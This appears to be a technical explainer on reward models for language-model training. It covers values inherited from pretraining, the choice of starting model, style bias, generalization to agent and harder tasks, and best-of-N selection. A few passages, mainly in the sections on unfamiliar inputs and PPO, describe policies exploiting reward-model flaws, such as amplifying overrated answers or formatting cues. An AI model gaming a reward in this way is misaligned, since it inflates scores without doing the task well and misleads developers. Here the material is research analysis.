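The teacher grades a limited set of answers, but the reward model has to score any text. For text the grades don't cover, its scores depend on the language model it started from. Reward models trained on identical labels but from different starting models can therefore differ in skill, in the values they favour and in how well they train a particular policy.

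### Replacing the output layer

A language model passes text through a stack of layers and produces a hidden state for each token, which is a list of several thousand numbers representing the text up to that point. The output layer turns each hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove the output layer and attach one that turns the hidden state into a single number. The standard design, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it, uses the hidden state at the answer's last token. The model reads from left to right, so only that position reflects the whole answer. If h is this hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length, the score is

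r = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Only the output layer, w, is new. In the 8B version of Llama 3.1, it has 4,096 weights, while the layer it replaces has about 525 million. The other layers carry over, along with nearly everything the model learned about language and the world. Training on the teacher's labels then adjusts all the layers, including w.

Freezing the starting model's layers and training only a new output network works poorly. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from a 2B Gemma model on 400,000 preference pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 72.1% when they trained the whole model, but 63.8% when they trained only the output network. The hidden states of an ordinary chat model evidently don't contain the preferences in a form that a small added network can extract.

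However, because the new weights start at random values, training the whole model at first shifts its hidden states in partly arbitrary directions. Yang and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that this can distort what the model learned in pretraining and make it less accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model can inherit values as well as knowledge from its starting model. In an earlier study, researchers had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data, but the one built from Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built from Meta's Llama favoured variants of "Freedom".

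Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this pattern was general. They took ten public reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, four built from Gemma 2 and six from Llama 3, and gave them 54 differently worded prompts asking for the best or the worst thing. The main test compared the scores the models gave to 263 words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and "communion" covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

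When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread) were 0.40 to 0.43, conventionally a medium effect. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the family that favoured a category would be higher than a random one from the other family about 61% of the time.

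The difference was clearer among the highest scores, which matter most when a policy is trained to maximise them. Among tokens shared by both families, the top ten for a Gemma reward model included on average five communion words and no agency words. The top ten for a Llama reward model included on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

A second dictionary, which covers moral concerns, also showed differences between the families. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama reward models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma reward models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. These results are harder to interpret because the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction when the prompt asked for the worst thing. A reward model might give certain words high scores regardless of the question.

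The public reward models also differed in size and training data. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models had more than 8 billion. To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns. They found the same split in both the chat versions and the versions that had only been pretrained, so it predates any training on preferences.

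They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. When reinforcement learning maximises a reward r with a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy gives an answer y the probability

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)) plus a constant. Any two language models therefore define a reward that would turn one into the other. The ratio can be huge for tokens that both models would almost never write, so the team multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities. A token whose probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1 then scores 0.35 × log(0.1/0.6), or about −0.63. A token that rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion scores almost zero.

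Under the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of all the tokens in the shared vocabulary. A formatting mark scored lowest and "Love" second lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 chat models from 1B to 70B parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. This comparison used only one prompt, but its results make it unlikely that the difference is specific to small models.

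### How much training removes them

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the 2B Gemma and 3B Llama chat models, using the same data, Bradley-Terry loss and settings for both. Two runs used about 77,000 curated preference pairs from the Skywork dataset. The others used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from a separate collection. The team saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and used it to score the whole vocabulary.

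In the Skywork runs, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed over the first four saved copies and then stayed roughly constant for the remaining two-thirds of training. Across the runs, the source of the data had little effect on the gap, but the gap shrank substantially only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

A reward model built from Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma one. Its gap with Llama did not narrow during the Skywork run and was still clear after 106,000 pairs. RM-Distiller used 10,000 instructions, near the bottom of this range, though its labels carry more information than the bare choices Christian and colleagues used.

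Two reward models trained on the same teacher labels can still differ in their values if they start from different models, just as they can with human labels, because the loss treats both kinds of label the same way. Suppose a user asks how to spend a free year. One draft suggests starting a business, another suggests moving closer to family, and both are sensible and well written. If the teacher graded few such cases, a reward model can match the teacher's grades equally well whichever draft it scores higher, so the starting model's leaning may determine which one that is. A test of agreement with the teacher could easily miss this, because the test pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs and so would also include few such cases.

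The experiments mostly scored single words, so the leaning's effect on full answers is less certain. The team also trained only a small set of added weights, and training every parameter might remove more of the original leaning.

Policies show a similar pattern. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama policies on the same feedback and measured how they balanced honesty against kindness in situations such as judging a friend's bad cake. This balance shifted most in the first quarter of training, and differences between the two starting models generally persisted to the end.

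### Which starting models work best

The starting model also affects the reward model's accuracy. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with different starting models, data and settings. The table compares seven starting models, all trained on the same mixture of about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o and 80,000 curated pairs. Tulu 3 is a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B by training it to imitate good answers, then training it on preference pairs, and then using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

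| Starting model | Average | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after imitation | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B after preference training | 68.7 | 62.8 | 86.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 61.7 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Meta's chat version) | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
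| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

Reward models scored up to eight points higher when trained from chat models than from the pretrained models behind them. The two best, one built from Qwen and one from Llama, had nearly equal averages, but the Qwen one was ten points better at mathematics and the Llama one was ten points better at safety. The 7B Qwen reward model even beat those built from 70B Llama and Tulu models at mathematics, which fits Qwen's own strength in the subject. Each row reports the best of several training runs, so differences of a point or less mean little.

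The labels mattered too, because a good starting model does not make up for training data that covers a skill poorly. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the starting model, training on the GPT-4o labels alone gave 75.4 on factual accuracy and 76.2 on staying on topic, while training on the curated pairs alone gave 62.5 and 92.3.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models built from 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters, all trained on the same small preference dataset. In each size range, the best starting model scored 3% to 14% higher on RewardBench than the Llama 3 model most developers used by default. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models were consistently better than Llama models. The starting models' scores on several common benchmarks correlated strongly (0.8 or above) with the quality of the resulting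 reward models, but no single benchmark reliably identified the best few starting models.

The two teams got different results for the later stages of chat training. Ahrabian and colleagues also started from the three Tulu models, and their reward models scored 84.2 on RewardBench when the starting model had been trained by imitation, 81.6 after it had also had preference training, and 80.2 after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found almost no difference in the average score. The teams used different tests, and Malik and colleagues used far more training data, which may have evened out differences between the starting models. Both teams found that a model trained to imitate good answers is a better starting point than one that has only been pretrained.

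Reward models also slightly favour text from their own starting model. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had the reward models rank them. Reward models built from Llama, Qwen and Tulu each ranked answers from their own family higher than the other reward models did. This bias remained when the team compared only reward models trained on the same data. Choosing a teacher from another model family does not remove the bias, because the bias comes from the starting model, not the labels.

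### Why PPO is less forgiving than selection

Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. They had Tulu 3 8B, after imitation training, write 16 answers to each question in seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then chose the answer it rated highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they chose. The reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation, so the benchmark may be less useful for choosing between two good ones.

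The results with PPO were quite different. The team trained the same Tulu policy with 17 of the reward models and tested it on nine sets of tasks. Before training, it had averaged 54.1 on them. The last two columns of the table can't be compared because they cover different tasks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, trained on the prompts used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
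| The same, with labels deliberately reversed | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models that matched the policy and its prompts, a 19-point difference on the benchmark changed the PPO result by barely one point. The best policy was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.6. PPO seems to need a reasonably good reward model, but higher accuracy beyond that level brought no visible gain.

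The reward models built from Llama Instruct were the best of the 17 at choosing among Tulu's answers, but they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the nine matched ones. The gap remained with a weaker KL penalty. Prompt mismatch seems to have hurt selection as well as fine-tuning. The two reward models trained on other prompts chose worse answers than most of the matched ones, despite good benchmark scores.

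This result comes from small groups and a single policy. "Lineage" also has a narrow meaning here, because Llama Instruct and Tulu descend from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. The value differences that Christian and colleagues traced to pretraining therefore probably don't explain the result. The team did not try reward models built from Qwen or Gemma because PPO is harder to run when the reward model and policy split text into tokens differently.

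The way the two methods work explains part of this. Best-of-16 can only return an answer that the original policy wrote, and its distribution of answers has a KL divergence from that policy of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. It also uses only the order of the scores, whereas PPO is affected by the size of the differences between them. Under the formula for the ideal policy, with the penalty weight of 0.05 that Malik and colleagues used, a score difference of 0.1 between two answers multiplies their relative odds by e², or about 7.4. A difference of 0.01 multiplies them by only 1.2, although best-of-16 would make the same choice in both cases.

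A reward model can therefore rank a policy's answers correctly and still train it badly, because its scores are too close together or vary with the wrong qualities. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the best reward model can depend on the policy being trained. The proof uses a simplified policy that stores a separate value for each answer, so it shows that such cases exist, but not that they explain the Tulu results.

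Two explanations are possible, but Malik and colleagues tested neither. A reward model whose training history differs from the policy's may start to misjudge the policy's answers sooner as PPO changes them. A preference for familiar text could also contribute. A reward model built from Llama Instruct might reward Tulu for sounding more like Llama Instruct, which would raise the score without improving the answers. Choosing among sixteen drafts from an unchanged policy leaves much less room for such a shift.

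### Preserving language ability may preserve bias

Yang and colleagues proposed the Generalizable Reward Model to remedy the damage that training does to the hidden states. It keeps the old output layer beside the new one. While the new layer is trained to score answers, the old one is still trained to generate the preferred answers, so the shared hidden states have to remain useful for generating text.

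The benefit was largest on unfamiliar data. With 40,000 training pairs and the 2B Gemma model, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 71.5% on held-out pairs from the same source, and from 70.3% to 78.7% on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With a 7B Mistral model and the same amount of data, the RewardBench score rose from 68.2 to 78.3. With 400,000 pairs, the gain shrank to about three points, which suggests the method helps most when labels are scarce. The language-modelling term in RM-Distiller uses the same idea.

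The same hidden states may also carry the starting model's values, so a loss that protects those states would protect unwanted leanings along with useful knowledge. Christian and colleagues examined Gemma and Llama versions of the Generalizable Reward Model and found a striking gap between agency and communion even after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs, about six times as many as in their own largest run.

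This comparison does not prove that the language term preserved the gap, because the public models also differed from the team's own in their data and training procedure. Christian and colleagues call for more targeted experiments. A clean test would train each starting model on the same pairs with and without the term. The term's effect could also depend on the text it uses. Training on the teacher's answers, as RM-Distiller does, might move the hidden states towards the teacher's values while still supporting fluent text.

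So far, the evidence for the accuracy gains is much stronger than the evidence for the added bias. A developer with few labels has good reason to use the language term, but should also compare reward models built from different starting models on questions where values conflict.

### Starting from the policy itself

Developers usually build the reward model from the same model that becomes the policy, according to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) also builds its reward model this way. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) gave the reason that the reward model then has the chat model's knowledge. A reward model that lacks some of the policy's knowledge could mark down a correct answer or fail to recognise an invented one.

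Malik and colleagues' PPO results support this practice, although the reward model and the policy do not need to start from exactly the same model. Two of the nine successful reward models started from the version of Tulu that had been through reinforcement learning, while the policy started from the version after imitation. These two reward models raised the policy's score to 59.8 and 59.9, about the same as the other seven did.

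A reward model built from the same starting model as the policy may share the policy's blind spots. The KL penalty already keeps the policy close to that starting model, and the reward model may also favour the same habits. Combining separately pretrained reward models is one way to reduce this overlap.

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) offers some evidence for starting from a model outside the policy's family. It trains a policy with GRPO, and the reward is the probability that another language model, the verifier, assigns to the policy's answer. The trained policies beat their untrained versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of direct comparisons. Using a verifier from another family also worked better than rewarding the policy for its own confidence. The paper's explanation is that a model from the same family can only reinforce what is already likely under the policy.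 But this method doesn't train a reward model, and a reward model trained on a teacher's labels gets information from outside the policy's family whichever model it starts from.

The evidence therefore favours starting from the policy or a closely related model when the reward model will supply the reward for PPO, and choosing the most accurate reward model, whatever model it started from, when it will only select answers. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished one. Developers can reuse stored teacher grades for each new starting model, so the teacher doesn't have to grade the same responses again.

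## How well the learned scores hold on unfamiliar inputs

To check a distilled reward model, developers usually set aside some of the pairs that the teacher graded and count how often the reward model picks the same answer as the teacher. These held-out pairs come from the same collection as the training pairs, so they contain similar questions, of similar difficulty, answered by the same models. Once the reward model is in use, its inputs can differ from that collection, and high agreement on held-out pairs guarantees little about how well it will score them.

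### Four ways the inputs change

Reward models can be much less accurate on subjects they weren't trained on. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained reward models from six language models on pairs of mathematical solutions. The reward models picked the right solution in 97.1% of held-out pairs, but averaged 50.5% on conversation and code, no better than guessing. Reward models trained on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the grades, averaged 75.2% on held-out pairs and 62.1% on mathematics and code.

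Unfamiliar tasks may be harder than the training tasks. Held-out agreement is an average, so a few hard questions barely affect it. The teacher also makes more mistakes on hard questions, and when the reward model copies a mistake, it counts as a success on the test.

Unfamiliar inputs may include answers from a different writer than those in the training data. If one model wrote most of the better answers in the training data, its style predicts the teacher's choice equally well there and on the held-out pairs. Style can also predict the preferred answer in public benchmarks. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that in RewardBench's mathematics questions, the preferred answer often puts its result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model that favours boxed results can score well on these questions without checking any mathematics.

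Finally, fine-tuning against the reward model changes which answers the policy produces, and so which answers the reward model must score. Suppose the reward model overrates one in a thousand of the original policy's answers by half a point and gives the rest equal scores. These answers hardly affect its agreement with the teacher on held-out data. But in the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty with weight 0.05, their odds are higher by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and their share of the output rises from 0.1% to about 96%. The teacher could grade the new answers, but only once training has begun to produce them.

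A judge can get better at picking the right answer while getting worse at the comparisons behind its choice. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to list criteria, compare two answers on each one and then name a winner. When they rewarded it only for naming the right winner, its accuracy on winners rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on the separate criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. When they also rewarded the separate comparisons and added guidance on which criteria to use, the two figures rose to 76.7% and 65.8%. Such a decline in the comparisons is harder to notice in a model that outputs one number, because it has no written criteria to inspect.

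### Substance against style

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench*, a test that largely removes differences between writers and deliberately varies style. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most pairs. For conversation, the team prompted it to insert a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked the result. For mathematics and code, the team sampled several answers and used known solutions or automatic tests to find a right one and a wrong one. GPT-4o then produced three versions of every answer: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

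Each pair gives nine comparisons. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" ones, the styles match in the three "normal" ones, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the three "hard" ones. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct short explanation, 4.47 to a copy in which "entanglement" had replaced "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

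The team tested nearly 40 reward models. These three show how differently style can affect the scores:

| Reward model (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The Skywork model had the best average, yet it did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons in mathematics (28.4%) and code (30.7%). SOLAR did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, which suggests that it gives higher scores to plain, short answers. A high score on the hard comparisons is therefore not enough to show that style has no effect on a reward model's scores, and the gap between its easy and hard results is more informative.

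Average scores are much higher now. Liu and colleagues released the Skywork-Reward-V2 models in 2025. The smallest, with 0.6B parameters, scores 74.4, above the best 8B model of the year before, and their best 8B model scores 92.8. That 8B model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in March 2026, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026). The highest score in Chen and colleagues' November 2026 comparison was 75.7, for their own 8B judge, but they did not include Skywork-Reward-V2. Averages can still hide a dependence on style, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which tries to remove such biases from reward models, keeps the easy and hard comparisons separate.

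### When a better rank meant a worse policy

A benchmark is supposed to show which reward model will train the best policy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this with nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each prompt, the team paired the answer a reward model scored highest with another drawn at random from that model's ranking. They then trained one policy per reward model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other and needs no reward model during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies' answers.

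The original Llama model received an Arena score of 1178. Five of the nine trained policies scored higher, up to 1216, and the other four scored between 1172 and 1176. The correlation between RewardBench rank and the final result was negative. The pattern is visible in five of the reward models, for which Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues list RewardBench scores:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Arena score of the trained policy |
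|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 87.6 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 89.0 | 1200 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 1173 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 1189 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 93.8 | 1173 |

Each Arena score is uncertain by about ten points. A lead of 31 points corresponds to winning roughly 54% of the votes, so the differences are modest. The team also chose only reward models near the top, and a correlation within such a narrow range can differ from the correlation across all models. When Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models, RewardBench scores correlated positively with scores on newer benchmarks overall, but models scoring above 90 on RewardBench did not consistently do better on the other benchmarks than models scoring about 80. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

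Frick and colleagues used their results to design a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. It contains 16,038 human votes on pairs of answers from 20 models, and 2,555 prompts that each have 32 answers from a single model and a way to check which are correct. Accuracy on the individual human votes predicted the Arena results best, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in ranking the 20 models predicted almost nothing. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any subject. But the team compared many measures using only nine reward models, so the 0.77 correlation is probably somewhat too high. They also trained only one starting policy, using DPO rather than PPO.

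Later benchmarks made it harder to score well by recognising the writer of an answer. RM-Bench and the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations mostly compare answers from the same model, and RewardBench 2 requires choosing the best of four answers. In a test of policies trained with PPO using four reward models, RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with performance on mathematics, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With so few reward models, either figure could be due to chance. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) notes that newer benchmarks also cover other languages, images and embodied agents. A trial run is still needed, since Malik and colleagues found that even RewardBench 2 scores predicted how well a reward model would select answers but were poor predictors of its results in PPO.

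### Hidden-state regularisation

Better training can also help a reward model score unfamiliar text. Yang and colleagues designed the Generalizable Reward Model for this purpose, training it to generate text as well as to score it. Its loss is a weighted sum of the Bradley-Terry loss and a text-generation loss, which the team derived by considering a hypothetical policy optimised to get high scores from the reward model during the reward model's training. They tried three versions of the text-generation loss, two based on DPO and a simpler one that makes the preferred answers more probable. With 40,000 training pairs, the simpler version did best, scoring 78.7% on the test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 71.6% and 76.6% for the DPO versions.

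With 400,000 pairs and the 2B Gemma model, the method raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2% on held-out pairs, from 73.4% to 79.8% on the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness test, and from 71.2% to 73.4% on human judgements of longer conversations. Testing only on held-out pairs would have missed most of the benefit. Combining three separately trained reward models also helped on unfamiliar data, but less consistently and with three times as much training.

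Some of the gains in total score are less certain than they appear. The ten-point gain on RewardBench with the 7B Mistral model and 40,000 pairs came largely from reasoning questions, where the score rose from 57.9 to 82.5. On the harder conversations, the score rose only from 50.7 to 52.4. The reasoning score was also unstable. With the same data, two other small changes to the loss produced reasoning scores of 43.6 and 79.7.

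RM-Bench gives an independent check because it includes an 8B version of the Generalizable Reward Model, which is regularised, and an ordinary reward model with the same starting model and data. On the hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer, the regularised model scored 48.6 and the ordinary model 43.3. On the easy ones, they scored 83.5 and 86.5 respectively. The regularised model depended less on style, but it was still close to guessing on the hard comparisons.

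Regularising the reward model also helped when it chose among many answers or trained a policy. Yang and colleagues sampled up to 405 answers per prompt and used a 7B reward model trained on the full preference dataset as the gold judge. Among the 7B models they tested, the answers chosen by the regularised reward model gained about 1.5 points on the gold judge's scale, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary one. In PPO training, the policies' gold scores soon began to fall with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with the regularised ones. The reward models they tested all learned from the gold judge's labels, so real human preferences might be harder to match.

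### Agent tasks outside the training set

Agents are language models that act step by step in an environment, such as an online shop or a simulated house. A reward model for agents has to judge partly finished attempts at tasks that may look nothing like its training data. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B reward model on three environments and tested it on six others.

AgentRM's labels come from the environment's scores rather than a teacher's judgements. An 8B policy, first trained on expert examples, explored each task as a tree of possible actions. From each new state, it ran the task to the end several times, and the environment scored the outcomes. The state's label was the average of these scores, updated as the search continued. The reward model learned to predict these labels by minimising squared error. This method avoids a teacher's biases, but it works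 only where the environment can score the outcome.

In the main test, an 8B Llama policy without any agent training made five attempts at each task, and an evaluator chose one. The judge in the last column is a prompted 8B model. These are the results on the six unfamiliar environments:

| Environment | Single attempt | Chosen by AgentRM | Chosen by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied planning (BabyAI) | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.3 |
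| Text adventures (Jericho) | 22.5 | 30.0 | 20.3 |
| Planning puzzles (PDDL) | 37.7 | 33.3 | 22.9 |
| Mazes | 52.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 |
| Looking up information with tools | 76.1 | 82.1 | 83.1 |
| Operating tools | 41.6 | 43.9 | 41.9 |

Across all nine environments, the average score was 52.7 for a single attempt, 61.5 with AgentRM and 52.1 with the judge. AgentRM raised scores in five of the six unfamiliar environments, though BabyAI resembles two of the training environments. The maze scores are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 mazes, so AgentRM's lead over the judge there may be two mazes. The judge was an untrained 8B model, which is weak, so the comparison is also little evidence about stronger judges.

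AgentRM also improved other policies, raising the average score of a 70B Llama policy from 62.4 to 74.9 and that of a 14B Qwen policy from 52.1 to 59.3. However, the Qwen policy's score for looking up information fell from 80.0 to 48.3, so a higher average can hide a severe failure on one task. On mathematics, choosing among five answers barely helped. The score fell from 81.1 to 79.1 on one test and rose from 48.4 to 49.2 on another.

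Xia and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a reward model transfers better than fine-tuning the policy, because a policy can overfit to the exact actions it was trained on. They changed the available actions in a household environment in five ways. AgentGym, a policy fine-tuned on that environment, succeeded 61.9% of the time on the original and averaged 36.3% across the original and the five variants. A policy guided by their reward model, AgentRM, averaged 52.4% and never fell below 48.5%. Part of this stability probably comes from the guided policy, which had not been trained on the original actions and so could not have overfit to them.

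### From easy problems to hard ones

A teacher can grade easy questions more reliably than hard ones, so it would be useful if a reward model trained on easy questions could grade the hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on competition mathematics. They trained policies and reward models on problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3 and evaluated them on all five levels. The labels marked individual steps as right or wrong. They came from human annotators in one dataset and from an automatic method based on known answers in the other, so they differ from a teacher's grades.

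The reward models were most useful for weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If three solutions give 12 and score 0.2 each, while one gives 15 and scores 0.9, weighted voting chooses 15, whereas majority voting would choose 12. With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34B policy answered 52.5% of the test problems correctly. Majority voting over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0% for policies trained on the easy problems, although some of the difference may come from the larger number of solutions. The advantage over majority voting was greater on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

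Fine-tuning transferred less well. PPO with a reward model trained on easy problems raised a 7B policy from 28.2% to 45.4% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on levels 4 and 5. The test had about 260 hard problems, so the policy solved roughly seven more of them. PPO on easy problems alone, with a reward for correct final answers, reached 14.1% on the hard ones, so letting the reward model grade hard problems added about two solutions.

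The team found a similar pattern in programming. When a reward model trained on introductory exercises chose among 16 programs from a 34B policy, the share of interview-level problems solved completely rose from 3.3% with one program to 10.7%, and the number of competition problems solved rose from none to three out of 100.

These policies were weak by current standards, but the results suggest that when a teacher's grades on hard questions are unreliable, training on its accurate grades for easier ones may still produce a reward model useful for selection. Such a reward model will not match a judge that works through the problem, as was clear from the Skywork model's scores on code, which were far below o3-mini's.

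### Reading rewards from a policy's probabilities

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model. As in the comparison of Gemma and Llama, the reward is the log ratio of two models' probabilities for an answer, multiplied by a constant β. Here the two models are the trained policy and the model it started from. Razin and colleagues call this an implicit reward model. An explicit one, like the distilled reward models described so far, has its own scoring layer. The two kinds can share the same starting model, data and loss, so comparing them isolates the effect of how they compute the score. The table gives average accuracy for the six starting models, which had 1B to 8B parameters.

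| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in different wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Conversation and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

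Explicit reward models handle new wording much better than implicit ones, but they have no general advantage on new subjects. The implicit models trained on UltraFeedback scored ten points higher than the explicit ones on mathematics and code.

The difficulty with wording arises because the implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of specific words. Suppose the starting model answers a question with "Yes" or "No" with a probability of 0.4 each, and "Certainly" or "Never" with 0.1 each. Training on pairs that prefer "Yes" to "No" might change these to 0.84, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05. With β equal to 1, the implicit reward is then 0.74 for "Yes" and −1.90 for "No", but −0.69 for both "Certainly" and "Never", so it does not distinguish between the two synonyms. Razin and colleagues prove that this happens for one-token answers when training changes only the output layer.

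An explicit model scores the hidden state of the whole answer. If h is the hidden state of a new answer, and h₊ and h₋ are those of the preferred and rejected answers in a training pair, one training step changes the new answer's score by an amount proportional to

h · (h₊ − h₋)

Hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so "Certainly" should lie closer to "Yes" than to "No", and its score rises along with that of "Yes". In a controlled experiment, researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer statements of agreement to disagreement. Both were 100% accurate on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

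Another possible explanation is that an implicit model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit model identified valid routes in 99.3% of unseen pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%. It could not produce a single valid route, so it had evidently learned to recognise them without learning to find them.

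Other comparisons give mixed results. In AgentRM's tests, the explicit model averaged 61.5 and the implicit one 54.7, but they learned from different labels. On RM-Bench, implicit models beat explicit ones trained on the same preference data in all four comparisons, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. The training data came mainly from general conversation and online questions, while most of RM-Bench's questions concern mathematics, code or safety. The implicit models may therefore have won because they do better on new subjects. When a distilled reward model has to score a changing policy, new wording appears constantly, which favours the explicit kind. For a new subject, it makes sense for a developer who already has a DPO-trained policy to test both.

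## Selecting answers and steering tokens with the reward model

A distilled reward model can improve a policy's answers without changing the policy. Best-of-N samples several complete answers from the policy and selects the one the reward model scores highest. Other methods use the reward model during generation, either to adjust the probability of each next token or to discard weak passages early.

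### Best-of-N

Best-of-N samples N answers independently from the policy and returns the one with the highest score. To see how far this moves the output from the original policy, rank everything the policy might write by score, and let u be the fraction that a given answer outscores. All N drafts rank below u with probability u^N, so best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by N · u^(N−1). With N equal to 16, the very best answers become 16 times as likely, while an answer in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-N returns gives the usual expression for its KL divergence from the policy:

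log N − (N − 1)/N

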